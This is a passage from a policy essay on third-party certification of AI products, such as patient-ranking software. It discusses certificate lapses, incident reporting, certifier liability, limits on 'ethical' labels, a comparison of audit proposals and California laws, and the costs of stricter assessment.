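Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated tests for what changes fastest.

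For the patient-ranking software, the assumptions might be a particular model, adult patients and a maximum error rate. Changing the colour of a button would not affect the certificate, but a new model or a decision to start ranking children would suspend it until the vendor had passed new tests.

Vendors might put off useful updates to protect their certificates. Suppose a vendor finds that its software ranks patients who speak little English too low. If correcting the fault means losing the certificate for three months, the vendor has a reason to wait. The scheme should let the vendor release the correction at once and mark the certificate "under review" in the meantime. Tests agreed in advance could shorten the review for routine updates.

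Scheme owners could write these rules into their contracts, as Malta's programme did with its requirements on material changes. A hospital could also require its vendor to report every change that affects the certificate. Assessors would have to work differently, though. Pratt, of the Partnership on AI, reports hearing from assessors that they do most of their work before a system goes into use.

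### Reporting incidents

Incident reports would help establish whether certified systems cause fewer problems than others. HITRUST already requires its certified organisations to report security breaches. An AI scheme could require reports of defined events, such as a ranking error that delayed a patient's treatment, and publish yearly totals alongside the number of certified systems in use.

The definition would need care, because a vendor that looks hard for errors will report more of them than one that doesn't, and simply ranking vendors by reported errors would penalize the better one. The scheme could be lenient about errors that vendors report promptly and withdraw certificates from vendors that hide them. Hospitals should also be able to report errors directly, since the vendor may never hear about a delayed treatment.

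People who work in the certification business also need a way to report misconduct. AB 1405 creates a channel for reporting misconduct by registered auditors and bans the auditors from retaliating against employees who use it. The Partnership on AI recommends similar protection for whistleblowers. Such a channel could expose copied reports or skipped reviews well before a customer noticed them, and it would cost much less than repeating every assessment.

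A proposed US federal law goes further and would give assessors a legal duty to report on their own clients. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a June 2026 discussion draft under which licensed verification organisations would oversee catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. They would have to notify the US attorney general, and those of participating states, if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. For ordinary business software, a duty to tell the scheme owner would be more proportionate.

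### Making certifiers liable

Suppose a certifier earns $60,000 by passing a weak applicant, and damages are its only possible loss. If the chance of a successful claim is 3%, damages would have to exceed $2 million to make refusing the better choice. If the chance is 10%, they would only have to exceed $600,000. Liability therefore works better alongside rechecks and public reports, which make mistakes easier to discover.

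Legislators could bar certifiers from disclaiming liability to people who reasonably relied on a negligently issued certificate. A public hospital could get similar protection by accepting a certificate only if the certifier agrees by contract to be liable to the hospital for it. The Partnership on AI recommends that assessors carry professional indemnity insurance once the insurance market is mature enough to offer it. Insurance would help ensure that victims get paid, but it would also reduce the financial penalty for a careless certifier unless its premiums rose.

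Too much liability might lead a certifier to refuse unusual systems, demand excessive paperwork or stop serving small firms whose fees don't justify the risk. Capping liability at several times the fee would limit these problems, but it would also weaken deterrence.

California considered moving in the other direction. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that would have given civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a designated private body had certified. This would have made certificates extremely valuable to careless companies and given them a strong reason to choose lenient certifiers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive.

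### Limiting the word "ethical"

A seal that reads "AI management system audited" describes roughly what was done, while "Ethical AI" claims that the system is good, which hardly any assessment could show. The wording seems to matter because, in a Swiss survey by Scharowski and colleagues, people trusted AI more after seeing a label that gave no accuracy figures. Nobody has compared the two wordings directly, but a survey could do so quickly and cheaply.

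Regulators could allow the word "ethical" only when a scheme meets certain conditions, as the EU does for "eco-friendly". Forum on Information and Democracy (2024), an international body that promotes democratic rules for technology, offers one possible list of conditions for certifying AI in the public interest, which includes a public-interest purpose, fairness in the use of data, privacy, non-discrimination and the involvement of affected people in developing the system. A vendor could meet all of these and still sell inaccurate software, so a medical product would also need performance tests.

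Restricting the word "ethical" would be simpler than defining it. A consumer regulator could publish guidance that the word implies tests of how a system treats people, and then ask sellers for their evidence. Scheme owners could also drop the word voluntarily, but they might lose some customers to rivals whose certificates have grander names, so a rule for everyone would be fairer.

### What existing proposals would change

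Several groups have written proposals for better assessment, but most focus on assessors' skills and conduct. The table compares the proposals with the two California laws on four of the points above. A dash means that a search found no specific requirement.

| Proposal or law | Who pays | Oversight of assessors | Publication | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI's proposal | Look for alternatives to payment by the client | An "auditor of auditors" | Summaries or redacted reports | Conclusions lapse when assumptions fail |
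| Partnership on AI | – | Peer review, complaints and discipline | Lists of members and disciplinary outcomes | Assessment throughout a system's life |
| Seville Declaration | – | Shared skills and ethical principles | – | Continuous evaluation |
| Chicago Principles | – | Assurance must be auditable and accountable | – | Continuously updated |
| SB 813 | The client may pay, but not according to the result | State designation | Annual report to the state | – |
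| AB 1405 | The client may pay | State register and misconduct reports | Auditors' methods, not their findings | – |

AVERI's proposal is the most thorough. It has four assurance levels, which show how far the auditors relied on the company's own account. Level 1 matches the best current practice, while level 2 requires more private information and a broader review of the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for the developers of the most advanced models. It would also suit cheaper certification marks, since a customer would learn a lot from a line such as "based entirely on the applicant's answers".

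*The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (A-LIGN, 2025) came out of a workshop of AI experts, including working auditors. The participants found that the field lacked agreed terms, qualifications and methods, and promised to develop a "minimum viable audit" for different uses. They also wanted the people an AI system affects to help plan and conduct its audit, which most of the other proposals leave out. The declaration doesn't mention who pays the auditors, which mattered so much in Gujarat. Auditors may find it easier to agree on better training than on changes to their own income.

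AIQA sells ratings, and its Chicago Principles are sensible, but a principle such as "auditable" has little force until someone other than AIQA can check whether AIQA follows it. According to GARP (2026), Chase Malackowski wants AIQ scores to function like an accreditation. If they did, companies would depend on the judgement of a rater that no one oversees.

American legislators have shown the most interest in verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes such organisations, announced in April that Virginia had passed a law to study the idea, and later that Connecticut's legislature had approved a voluntary pilot. DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that an Illinois law, AISMA, was the only AI law in the country to require third-party audits. The law also entitles auditors to all the material they need. In September, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled and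 expected other states to follow California.

These laws will have little direct effect on ethics badges. SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verification organisation, and the state has until 2028 to decide how to designate such organisations. AB 1405 covers only audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so the seller of a general "responsible AI" badge could stay off the register. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are compulsory or expected.

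### Costs and other objections

Stricter certification would cost more, and the increase would be hardest on small firms. The new system in Gujarat paid auditors nearly twice the old price, partly because the old price hadn't covered the work. A vendor that now pays $349 for a questionnaire might have to pay many thousands for an assessment. Some small firms would give up their marks. That would do little harm if the marks meant little, but it would hurt careful firms that can't afford a better one. Schemes could limit the harm by reserving full assessments for risky uses and letting one report satisfy several customers. SB 813 requires the state to accept existing reports where practical.

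Oversight costs money too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors shared that equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The final law is different, so its fees may be too, but fees that high could drive out small audit firms and leave the market to large ones.

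There may also be too few good assessors. Some auditors hesitate to take on AI because they see no clear standard for it, according to Compact, a Dutch magazine on IT auditing. Requiring thousands of new audits at once would tempt certifiers to hire anyone available. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than there were plants to assign them, which is some reason for optimism, though they already knew how to measure pollution. AI assessors would need training first, so it would make sense to require audits for only a few high-risk uses at first, such as ranking patients.

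Compulsory criteria could also entrench today's poor methods. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful", and they want standing boards to oversee the standards. This is a good argument against writing a particular fairness test into law, but a weaker one against requiring random rechecks, public reports or limits on advice, because these don't depend on a settled definition of fairness. Legislators could require these measures now and leave the fairness tests to a body that can revise them more easily.

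That body might end up serving the industry. California's working groups on verification must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers will know which tests are realistic, but their employers would benefit from easy ones. Gujarat's software reduces the risk in one area, because lobbying can't influence a random draw. Rechecks are more vulnerable: Duflo and colleagues measured only two years of results, and warn that the people doing the rechecks could eventually start colluding with the auditors. Rotating the rechecking firms and paying them from a fund that certifiers don't control would each make collusion harder.
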